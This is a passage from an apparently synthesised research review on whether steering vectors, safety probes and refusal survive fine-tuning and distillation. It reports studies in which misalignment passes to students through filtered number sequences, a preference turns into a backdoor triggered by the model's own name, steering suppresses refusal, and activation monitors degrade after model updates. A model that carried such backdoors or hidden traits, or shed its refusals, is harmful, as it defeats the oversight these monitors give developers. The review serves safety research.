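A share of 1 means the donor's vectors helped as much as the recipient's own. The table also lists the gain from the recipient's own vectors, in percentage points averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Recipient | Gain from own vectors | Share, base donor | Share, instruction-tuned donor | Share, mathematics donor |
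|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 22.2 | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10.4 | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 22.8 | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24.4 | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 3.1 | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 28.5 | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8.3 | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 18.4 | 0.74 | – | – |

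In ten of the 14 transfers, the recipient got at most 38% of the gain that its own vectors provided, so Sinii and colleagues' conclusion that the directions are "largely preserved" under fine-tuning seems too generous. The negative share amounts to a loss of only one point. The share of 0.05 is more serious, because the donor's vectors added 1.5 points where the recipient's own added 28.5.

Vectors transferred better from a base model to its instruction-tuned version (shares of 0.94, 0.55 and 0.74) than in the opposite direction (0.38, 0.36 and 0.28). This is encouraging, since developers normally train in that order. But neither the share nor retention is a good summary by itself. The 7B base model's vectors added 24.4 points in the base model but only 1.7 in the instruction-tuned one, a retention of 0.07. The instruction-tuned model already scored 35.8% without any vectors, so it had much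 less room to improve.

The transfer also depended on a surface feature, the chat template, which is the fixed text that surrounds a user's message and marks who is speaking. The Llama results in the table come from models that used the same template. When the instruction-tuned model used a different one, moving vectors between the models in either direction changed the recipient's score by less than 0.2 points.

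Some effects of these vectors are superficial. In the 7B mathematics model, a vector trained for the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain. The transfer experiment used vectors at every layer, so part of the benefit that transferred between models may have come from making certain opening words more likely.

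### Removing the content of the question

A vector may transfer better if it contains less that is irrelevant to the behaviour. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove two kinds of irrelevant material from a vector for reflection, which is when a model pauses to check its work or change its approach. Models often reflect needlessly, so the researchers used a negative α to reduce it.

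An earlier method, SEAL, finds places where a model reflects by searching for words like "wait" and "verify". Zhuang and colleagues took 541 of these places and had the model regenerate the text from each one ten times. The model never reflected again at 292 of them. It reflected in at least eight of the ten attempts at 36, and the researchers kept only those.

Next they removed directions associated with the question. They gave the model each of 100 mathematics questions without an answer, averaged the hidden states for each question, and found the four directions along which these averages varied most. If the columns of *V* are those directions and *d* is the vector extracted from one problem, the cleaned vector is

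*d*′ = *d* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*d*)

In the two-entry example, if the rude prompts had mostly been about geometry and the polite ones about algebra, the subtraction might have given (3, 2). Removing the component along (0, 1), the direction that tracks subject matter, restores (3, 0).

Zhuang and colleagues extracted the final vector from one small reasoning model, then applied it unchanged to two others with the same architecture. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

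| Model | No steering | SEAL | Filtered and cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The improvement over SEAL was 5 points in the source model and 5 and 6 points in the other two, so the improvement carried over fully. SEAL's own vector also transferred, though it helped DeepScaleR only a little. Zhuang and colleagues didn't extract new vectors from those two models, so it is unknown how close the old vector came to the best possible result.

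Most of the benefit came from choosing better examples. In a test on the source model with shorter answers, SEAL scored 42.6%. Removing question content raised this to 44.2%, and filtering the examples raised it to 49.6%. Doing both gave 50.4%, only four more correct answers out of 500 than filtering alone. This comparison covered only the source model, so either step could be responsible for the better transfer to other models.

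Zhuang and colleagues think filtering helps because unstable places dilute the signal with noise. But vectors made from 36 randomly chosen places did as well as SEAL's, which used all 541. If random noise were the main problem, the smaller samples should have done worse. The unstable places may instead shift the vector consistently in a wrong direction, such as one tied to the keywords.

Together, the two steps complicate the claim that meaning is the best anchor. Filtering is consistent with the claim, since it discards examples that match only on the surface. But projection discards part of what the question means. A vector for reflection should work equally well on geometry and algebra, so sensitivity to the subject is a defect. As with refusal, a useful direction has to depend on the right distinction in meaning and not on others.

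### Steering with reworded prompts

Nadaf tested whether function vectors, which make a model perform a simple task such as giving a word's opposite, still work when the prompt is reworded. Each vector was the average hidden state for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them. Each of the 12 tasks had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". He applied a vector from one template to prompts in the other seven. The table gives accuracy for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and robustness is the second score divided by the first.

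| Task | Same template | Other templates | Rewording robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 73.8% | 74.4% | 1.01 |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0.89 |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% | 0.95 |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% | 0.79 |
| Colour of an object | 35.7% | 36.5% | 1.02 |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% | 0.89 |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% | 1.05 |
| Capital letters | 41.3% | 34.8% | 0.84 |
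| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% | 0.95 |

These vectors don't depend much on the template. Even the vectors for the two spelling tasks, which concern only the form of a word, are fairly robust. However, Nadaf reported the best result over many layers and strengths, so an operator who had to choose a layer and strength in advance might do worse.

The table leaves out three tasks whose vectors stayed below 10% accuracy even on their own template: reversing a word, reversing the sentiment of a sentence, and naming the category an object belongs to. The category task reached 90.2% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, so steering can work for it. Writing words in capitals worked in Llama and Gemma but reached at most 8.8% in Mistral. Vectors that worked poorly on other templates had usually worked poorly on their own, which suggests bad extraction rather than sensitivity to wording.

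The similarity in direction between two templates' vectors was a poor predictor of successful transfer. After Nadaf accounted for the task, the vectors' cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. He compared templates within one model, not a model before and after fine-tuning. Still, it would be risky to infer from a test of a new vector alone that an old vector will keep working.

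### Persona vectors after post-training

The vectors discussed so far concern reasoning and simple tasks. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested directions closer to safety. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, here "evil", sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The researchers extracted them at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and applied them to later versions. They steered with

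*h* + *c* · μ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where μ is the average length of the hidden states in the model they were steering. The strength *c* is therefore a fraction of that length, which stops a change in the scale of hidden states from looking like a change in the vector's effect.

Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Even very early ones still steered the finished chat model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. This is still a substantial overlap, because random vectors in that space are almost perpendicular. An early vector can evidently keep working after the model's own direction has changed considerably.

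A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results, except that "evil" vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on its chat version. Preference training had also weakened the effect of the "evil" and sycophantic vectors in OLMo-3. Such training is meant to suppress both traits, so how well a vector keeps its effect may depend on whether the new training opposes its trait.

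Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the "evil" vector from three styles of text: character descriptions, dialogue and narration. A vector from one style usually worked on the others. The narration vector raised the trait score in dialogue by 25.5 points out of 100, more than the dialogue vector did (18.8). Only the dialogue vector's effect on narration, 3.7 points, was not statistically significant.

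### Steering built into the weights

An operator can also change the weights so that steering happens automatically. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a preference for short answers into five models, then fine-tuned all their weights. If *L* is the average length of an answer, the share of the effect that remained is

(*L*_original − *L*_fine-tuned) / (*L*_original − *L*_steered)

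After supervised fine-tuning, the models kept an average of 0.73 of the steering effect. Three Llama models kept all of it or more, but Qwen3-14B kept 0.29 and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the average was 1.03. This training alone shortened the answers of unsteered models much less, so the steering had lasted.

Glass and colleagues ran the same test on steering that suppressed refusal. The steering kept 98% of its effect after reinforcement learning but only 31% after supervised fine-tuning, even though only about 0.1% of the new examples were refusals. Fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights, so the models had apparently learned another way to refuse. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself weakens steering less. It does fit the idea that how well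 steering lasts depends on which behaviors the new data train against.

The effect of steering may also transfer to another model through text alone. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that student models trained on a steered teacher's outputs come to align with the steering vector.

### A parallel from safety probes

None of these experiments compares a meaning-based vector with an equally strong surface-based one after the same fine-tuning. The closest comparison involves probes, which read a direction instead of adding it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged after further training. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still there but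 had moved.

Across all the changes Duan tried, including storing weights less precisely, 57% of personal-information probes, 36% of harmfulness probes and 8% of refusal probes had drops of this size. Duan suggests that the presence of specific personal details is closer to a surface feature, and that fine-tuning displaces surface features more easily than broad semantic ones. The refusal probes fit this explanation well, because their data contrasted unsafe prompts with safe ones that looked unsafe, and alarming words alone couldn't separate the two.

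The probes for personal information may also have deteriorated for other reasons. They were weaker from the start, with a median AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for harmfulness, and some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information. That training can't be the whole cause, because in a smaller set of tests these probes lost a similar amount under each of three kinds of fine-tuning. A follow-up, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), found that ordinary probes trained on the same refusal dataset clearly deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals, so their stability isn't guaranteed.

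Duan could usually repair a probe without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. In one set of tests, this restored all 111 probes that needed repair. An old steering vector would need a map in the opposite direction, from the old hidden states to the new ones, which Duan didn't test.

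## What distillation passes from teacher to student

A fine-tuned model keeps most of its old weights, so a property can last because training never disturbed it. Distillation offers no such protection, because the student may start from different weights and learns about the teacher only from its outputs.

How much the outputs reveal depends on the kind of distillation. In text-based distillation, the student sees only the tokens that the teacher chose. In logit-based distillation, it also sees the teacher's logits, which are the scores for every possible next token before softmax. If the teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, the logits reveal this split in one example, while a student that sees only text has to infer it from many. Fang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) that if the logits identified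 the correct next token and nothing else, logit-based distillation would reduce to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Retention needs adjusting too. Dividing the student's score by the teacher's would credit distillation with anything the student could already do. A better measure is the share of the gap that distillation closes:

share passed on = (*s*_after − *s*_before) / (*t* − *s*_before)

Here *t* is the teacher's score and *s* is the student's. If the teacher refuses 90% of harmful requests and the student's refusals rise from 60% to 75%, the share is 0.5, although the student now refuses 83% as often as the teacher.

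### Preferences hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a teacher can pass a preference to a student through unrelated text. A teacher with a system prompt that made it prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same procedure with other animals. They told the teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the prompt about cats. The researchers then asked the student what its favourite animal was, wording the question 50 ways.

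The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B named cats 67.7% of the time after such training, up from 2.0%. Misalignment can pass in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to make a teacher misaligned. A Qwen student trained only on that teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, up from zero.

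One explanation is token entanglement, which Zur, Ying and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each token's score depends on its own row of the output matrix *W*. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state *h* has dimensions, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. If *h* moves by δ*w*_owl, the score of another token *j* changes by δ(*w*_j · *w*_owl). If the row for "087" overlaps with the row for "owl", a teacher with a preference for owls will write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same may pick up the preference.

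*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the geometric part of this idea on a preference for a digit. The researchers read the student's preference through substitute output rows whose overlap with neighbouring tokens they had set by hand. Rows with no overlap produced no leakage, and the increase in score grew with the overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 27 rows. Most of the neighbouring tokens were other numbers, so this is weaker evidence about how a preference gets from numbers to animals. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean several things. The two may become more probable together, their output rows may point in similar directions, or a hidden state may reveal the animal without controlling the model's answer.

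Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. They traced it to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, hiding those positions from the student during training eliminates the effect.

Liu and colleagues' preference gap helps to explain why filtered numbers still contain a signal. For a prompt *p* and an answer *r*, the gap is

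*G*(*p*, *r*) = log *P*(*r* | biased system prompt, *p*) − average of log *P*(*r* | neutral system prompt, *p*)

The average of *G* over answers that the biased teacher writes equals the average KL divergence between the biased and neutral predictions. This average is therefore positive whenever the biased prompt changes the teacher's choice of numbers at all, even if no single sequence looks unusual.

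### The prompt as a steering vector

These accounts locate the signal in the data but don't explain how it becomes a general preference in the student. Blank and colleagues propose that the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. They measured both at the marker that opens the model's answer, averaging over number prompts *x*:

*v*_teacher = average of [ *h*_original(trait prompt, *x*) − *h*_original(neutral prompt, *x*) ]

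*v*_student = average of [ *h*_student(neutral prompt, *x*) − *h*_original(neutral prompt, *x*) ]

The teacher's vector is the shift that the prompt causes in the original model, and the student's vector is the shift that training causes. The researchers measured their similarity as cos(*v*_teacher, *v*_student), averaged over all layers, during the first 1,000 updates. It rose steadily for every trait but stayed at about 0.1 in control students, which trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

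A high cosine could reflect something that all the traits share, such as the effect of any emotional prompt on number sequences. The researchers therefore subtracted the average vector across traits from each trait's vector. The teacher's and student's vectors for the same trait were still very similar, while those for different traits typically had a cosine near zero.

They then tested whether the vectors cause the preference. They removed the system prompt and added *v*_teacher while the original model wrote numbers, and students trained on those numbers still acquired the preference. When they instead kept the system prompt but removed *v*_teacher from the hidden states, the effect on students almost disappeared.

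The researchers added the student's vector, *v*_student, to the original model, which raised the rate of the trait without any training. In the trained student, they reset the component along *v*_student to its value in the original model, which removed more than half of the preference. They didn't set the component to zero because that could have produced hidden states unlike any the model normally has. They acknowledge that the vector explains most of the effect but not all of it. The tests gave similar results when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary instructions instead of writing numbers.

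If the account is right, a trait should pass only when its vector can steer the model. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen. How often steering produced an animal correlated with how often a trained student named it (0.752). Steering never produced raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences passed to a student. Steering worked well for peacocks, but that preference had not transferred after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it had transferred at about the expected rate.

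In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) applied a steering vector to certain layers of the teacher. They report that the vector partly reappeared in the student's hidden states at the same layers.

### Vectors without a meaning

To test whether the vector must have a meaning, Blank and colleagues replaced the system prompt with other steering vectors. Some represented a recognisable style, such as talking like a pirate or writing like Shakespeare. Two others, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, had little effect on the teacher's ordinary writing, and the rest were random.

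The students learned every vector, including the random ones. Within 1,000 updates, the similarity between the teacher's vector and the student's always exceeded 0.5. But students showed a recognisable new trait only when the vector also produced that trait in the teacher.

A simplified calculation shows why a vector can pass without a meaning. Suppose that the teacher adds a small vector *v* to its last hidden state, and that training can change only the student's last hidden state *h*. The teacher's next-token probabilities are *q* = softmax(*W*(*h* + *v*)), and the student's are *p* = softmax(*Wh*). The student's loss falls fastest when *h* moves in the direction *W*ᵀ(*q* − *p*). The product of that direction with *v* is

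*v* · *W*ᵀ(*q* − *p*) ≈ Var_p(*Wv*)

The right-hand side is the variance in how much *v* changes the scores of the possible next tokens. Because a variance cannot be negative, training pushes the student towards *v* unless *v* changes the scores of all the likely tokens equally. This applies to a random vector as much as to a vector for cats, even when every likely token is a digit.

In a real model the push is weak. Blank and colleagues found that it accumulated with Adam, a common optimizer that scales each weight's update separately, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients dominated. Nief and colleagues got the effect with plain gradient descent after adjusting its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result.

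So a signal can survive distillation without having a meaning in the text, which complicates the general claim. Its meaning inside the model determines what it does there. A slight bias in the choice of digits passed to the student, though it is about as superficial as a property of text can be. The preference for cats appeared only because the vector that produced the bias also represented cats.

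### Full fine-tuning, system prompts and other models

The effect is much less robust than the striking examples suggest. When Blank and colleagues trained all of a student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, none of the three models showed a stronger preference than it had before training. When they used strong steering vectors instead of system prompts to give the teacher the trait, full training passed on some of it, but less than LoRA did.

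Nief and colleagues found that transfer first strengthens and then weakens as the rank of the LoRA correction increases. In one experiment with Qwen, the share of answers naming a wolf was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% before training. Full fine-tuning removed the effect. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, which seems fair for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

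The acquired preference also depended heavily on a surface feature. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but with the default prompt, which introduced it as Qwen, it did so in only 0.9%. The name should have no bearing on a favourite animal, so changing it counts as a rewording, and rewording robustness was about 0.01. In students trained with the default prompt, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the preference, so these students had in effect learned a backdoor triggered by their own name.

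Transfer between different models is weaker still. Liu and colleagues had three teachers write 40,000 number sequences each. Each student then trained on the 10,000 sequences from a teacher that the student itself scored as having the largest preference gap. This selection should have helped the student pick up the signal. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that showed a preference for owls, followed by the percentage that were misaligned.

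| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4, 45.2 | 1.0, 0.4 | 2.1, 0.2 |
| Llama | 1.0, 0.4 | 6.8, 0.8 | 1.5, 0.4 |
| Gemma | 2.1, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 29.3, 8.2 |

The teacher's preference does not reliably transfer even between models of different sizes in one family. Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by the 7B teacher that preferred cats, and the change in the students' preference for cats ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. The simplified calculation suggests why. Another model has a different *W* and different hidden states, so training still moves it in a direction that reproduces the teacher's numbers, but that direction need not match the student's own direction for cats.

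Richer text may be less restricted in carrying behaviour between model families. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which unsafe behaviour passed from one family to another through filtered records of AI agents' actions. Even after filtering, such records could contain traces of the behaviour itself, which another model could learn in the ordinary way.

A developer who knows which trait to worry about can limit its transfer. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the student moves too far along the trait's direction, somewhat like ProCon's penalty for refusal. Misaligned answers in the Qwen student fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. The result also supports the causal account, since restricting movement along one direction removed most of the behaviour.

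### Whether refusal passes to students

Unlike a hidden preference, refusal can appear openly in a teacher's outputs, so a student from another model family can learn to imitate it. But most students can already refuse before distillation starts, so a measurement afterwards combines refusal learned from the teacher with refusal the student retained from earlier training.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with the models they started from. On two refusal measures, the distilled models averaged 59.4% and 50.7%, which were 1.29% and 4.93% lower than before distillation. The students therefore kept at least nine tenths of their original average refusal scores.

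The students do not seem to have gained anything from R1, however. The paper also gives averages for all seven R1 models, including the teacher, and if these are unweighted, R1 itself must have scored about 68% and 67%. R1 refused more often than the students, yet they moved slightly away from it, so the share passed on was negative. R1's training text was meant mainly to teach reasoning, and a student can't learn many refusals from text that contains few of them.

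Distilling a teacher's refusals directly doesn't necessarily make the student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and trained three students on its final answers, without the reasoning. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail, where the teacher's rate was 3.1%.

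| Student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The change in Llama was not statistically significant, but repeated runs confirmed the other two. All three students also got worse at school mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing outright. Another model classed 33.1% of o1-mini's answers this way. Removing them reduced or reversed the harm to safety, though mathematics scores still fell. Boundary answers differ from one-sentence refusals in both content and form, so the result doesn't show which is responsible. Li and colleagues' work on long, structured answers suggests form could matter. A control group trained on o1-mini's answers to harmless questions would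 also help, because ordinary fine-tuning can damage refusal by itself.

Including the teacher's reasoning creates another problem, because a safe final answer may follow reasoning that a student should not imitate. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training students on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1, including the reasoning. Attack success rates stayed high. The researchers found risky patterns in the reasoning before the safe answers, such as a lack of any awareness of safety. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

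The refusals of distilled reasoning models can also depend on small differences in wording. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined R1's 8B Llama student. For some prompts, the first sentence of its reasoning determined whether it refused, and opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. R1's 7B Qwen student showed the same patterns. The two students started from different weights, so the patterns probably came from R1's text. By contrast, refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, developed more gradually during its reasoning.

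This is fairly direct evidence that distillation can pass on a link between particular phrases and refusal. A student can already recognise harm from its own pretraining, so it needs the teacher only for the readout, which maps that recognition to refusal. The readout these students learned from R1 seems to be partly tied to wording.

### A watermark in stable directions

Model owners have tried to design watermarks that survive distillation. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, place a watermark in hidden-state directions that a copier would find hard to disturb. They look for directions that matter for predicting text but change little when the model is compressed.

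Let *r* be the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer, and let *g* be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to *r*. The method computes two matrices:

*F* = average of *gg*ᵀ

*C* = average of (*r* − *a*(*r*))(*r* − *a*(*r*))ᵀ

Here *a* is a random distortion meant to imitate compression. It squeezes *r* into fewer dimensions, adds noise to it, or sets some of its entries to zero. Each direction *u* then gets the score

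λ(*u*) = (*u*ᵀ*Fu*) / (*u*ᵀ*Cu*)

This ratio has the same form as Dasgupta and colleagues' ratio for meaning-level directions, but it compares the effect on predictions with the error from compression. The chosen directions are therefore stable and useful to the model, but they need not represent meaning.

Ding and colleagues leave out the highest-scoring directions, because changing them damages the model, and the lowest-scoring ones, because a mark there is easy to remove. They use several secret vectors within the remaining directions and fine-tune the model so that, on a secret set of prompts, its hidden states lean to a chosen side of each vector. The choice of side for each vector encodes one bit of a message. To check a suspect model, the owner reads the bits and averages how far the states lean toward the chosen sides to get a detection score.

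| Model | Score before | Score after LoRA | Score after distillation | Bits correct after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.09 | 6.78 | 5.84 | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.00 | 4.22 | 3.17 | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.09 | 3.47 | 3.14 | 75.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.84 | 3.78 | 3.23 | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.75 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 100% |

Distillation preserved the detection scores better than the messages. Unmarked models scored between −0.22 and 1.37, so every distilled model still scored higher than its unmarked counterpart. The bit accuracies are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests an eight-bit message. If so, random guessing would get at least five bits right 36% of the time, so a bit accuracy of 62.5% (five of eight) is no evidence of a mark.

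The results are also somewhat inflated, because Ding and colleagues chose the number of directions for each model after seeing how well the mark survived. They tried five settings per model. The best setting for Llama-2 kept 96% of the score, but the median over all 25 combinations of model and setting was 53%. With one setting for Mistral, the score after distillation was negative.

Looking for stable directions seemed to help. Without the compression test, Llama-2's score fell from 4.47 to 0.96 after distillation. It kept 21% of its original score, compared with 96% under the full method.

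The larger limitation is that Ding and colleagues define distillation narrowly. They assume that the copier preserves the model's main internal representations, and they explicitly exclude a student that is free to reorganise its hidden states. The owner also needs access to the suspect model's weights. These assumptions don't cover a company that trained a different model on the teacher's text, and the mark would have no obvious way to reach that student.

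### A mark written into the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the text itself. A separate model rewrites 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces on mathematics problems, keeping the logic and answer but adding an arbitrary statement such as "x137 = 666". If a suspect model later completes "x137 =" with 666, it probably learned from the marked traces.

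The teacher was the 7B Qwen model distilled from R1, and two of the three new students came from the Llama family. The table gives the detection rate with 5 and 20 test queries. Direct insertion adds the same statement with some surrounding text instead of rewriting the trace. The red-green watermark is the kind Gloaguen and colleagues used, applied here to all of the teacher's output.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
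|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rewriting | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Direct insertion | 0.77, 1.00 | 0.27, 0.52 | 0.84, 1.00 |
| Red-green watermark | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.39, 0.88 |

Trace rewriting gave false alarms in at most 2% of trials with students trained on unmarked traces. The mark passed between model families because it was an explicit statement that any student could learn, unlike a hidden preference for owls. The red-green watermark may work better than it appears to here, since its test relies on accumulating weak evidence and 20 answers are few.

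The mark remained detectable after Ma and colleagues paraphrased the traces, filtered out text near equations or used a distillation method designed to remove watermarks. Paraphrasing even made detection easier. These tests all changed the training text, so they roughly measure robustness to rewording. The researchers didn't report fine-tuning the students again on other data, which would test how long the mark lasts after a student learns it.

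Their other experiments rewrote traces to make them poor training material. When the rewriting prompt asked for obscure, densely technical language, one Llama student's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, although the rewritten traces kept the correct answers. Students lost at most three points when the teacher itself was given nearly the same style instruction, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence that students learn mostly from wording. Either the teacher largely ignored the instruction, or the rewriting removed something more important than plain language.

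Ma and colleagues also compared the arbitrary equation with two meaningful marks. Students learned to answer "Canada Goose" when asked who their teacher was, or "Yes" when asked whether they had learned from watermarked outputs. Five queries were enough to detect either mark reliably, except for the "Yes" mark in Llama-3.2-3B, where the equation had also been hard to detect. The goose mark was easier to detect in that student, but the "Yes" mark is just as meaningful, so meaning alone doesn't explain the difference.

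## Other explanations of why a property lasts

A property may survive fine-tuning for reasons other than being anchored in meaning. The model may have several independent ways of producing it, or may have learned it from unusually varied examples. Later training may need the same abilities and so preserve them. A model may also stay harmless only because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. These explanations often predict the same result, so the most useful experiments are those for which they predict different results.

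| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Meaning | With strength, training data and number of components held equal, a property tied to meaning outlasts one tied to wording |
| Redundancy | Damage to one component barely matters, and a set of separate word-based rules lasts as well as a set of meaning-based ones |
| Breadth of examples | Retention rises with the variety of the original examples, even if their number stays the same |
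| Overlap with needed abilities | The same property lasts through one later task and fades during another, depending on what each task uses |
| Missing knowledge | Harmless training cannot bring the ability back, but the missing facts can, in training data or in the prompt |

### Several routes to a refusal

A model with several routes to refusal may keep refusing after fine-tuning because at least one route survives, whether or not the routes depend on meaning. Suppose fine-tuning disables each route with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. A model with one route then keeps its refusals 20% of the time, a model with five routes 67% of the time, and a model with ten routes 89% of the time.

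*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* shows that training can give a model redundant ways to refuse. Suppressing all ten of the refusal directions identified in Llama3-8B raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%, so the model must have had other ways of refusing. In a comparison model that could reuse its earlier directions during training, the same test raised the rate to 97%. But these tests did not change the weights, and fine-tuning might disable every way of refusing at once if they all end in the same readout.

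*When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests that fine-tuning can weaken refusal without removing the signal for it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger. Ten safety examples then brought the attack success rate back to 0%. The paper also copied the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the fault began, because a model computes its next token almost directly from that state.

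A behaviour can also outlast the components that produce it. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the components that support refusal in Llama-3-8B through successive stages of safety training. The set changed gradually, and different sets that could support refusal overlapped only partly. It is still unclear whether distributing refusal across components helps it survive later fine-tuning by someone else, because Nguyen and colleagues compared concentrated and distributed refusal only in models as first trained.

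### More safety examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also provides a rough test of breadth. Its researchers gave two copies of each model extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both copies then had an attack success rate of 0%. The table shows the rates after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

| Model and new data | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
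|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The larger set helped every time, most clearly in the first row, where retention was 0.40 instead of 0.14. With LoRA, the order reversed in Qwen on Alpaca, though both rates were very low (0.1% and 2.5%).

The comparison doesn't isolate variety. With five passes and 20 examples per update, training on the larger set also took about 2,500 updates instead of 64. A proper test of variety would hold the number of examples and updates fixed and change only how much the examples differ.

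### Abilities that later training needs

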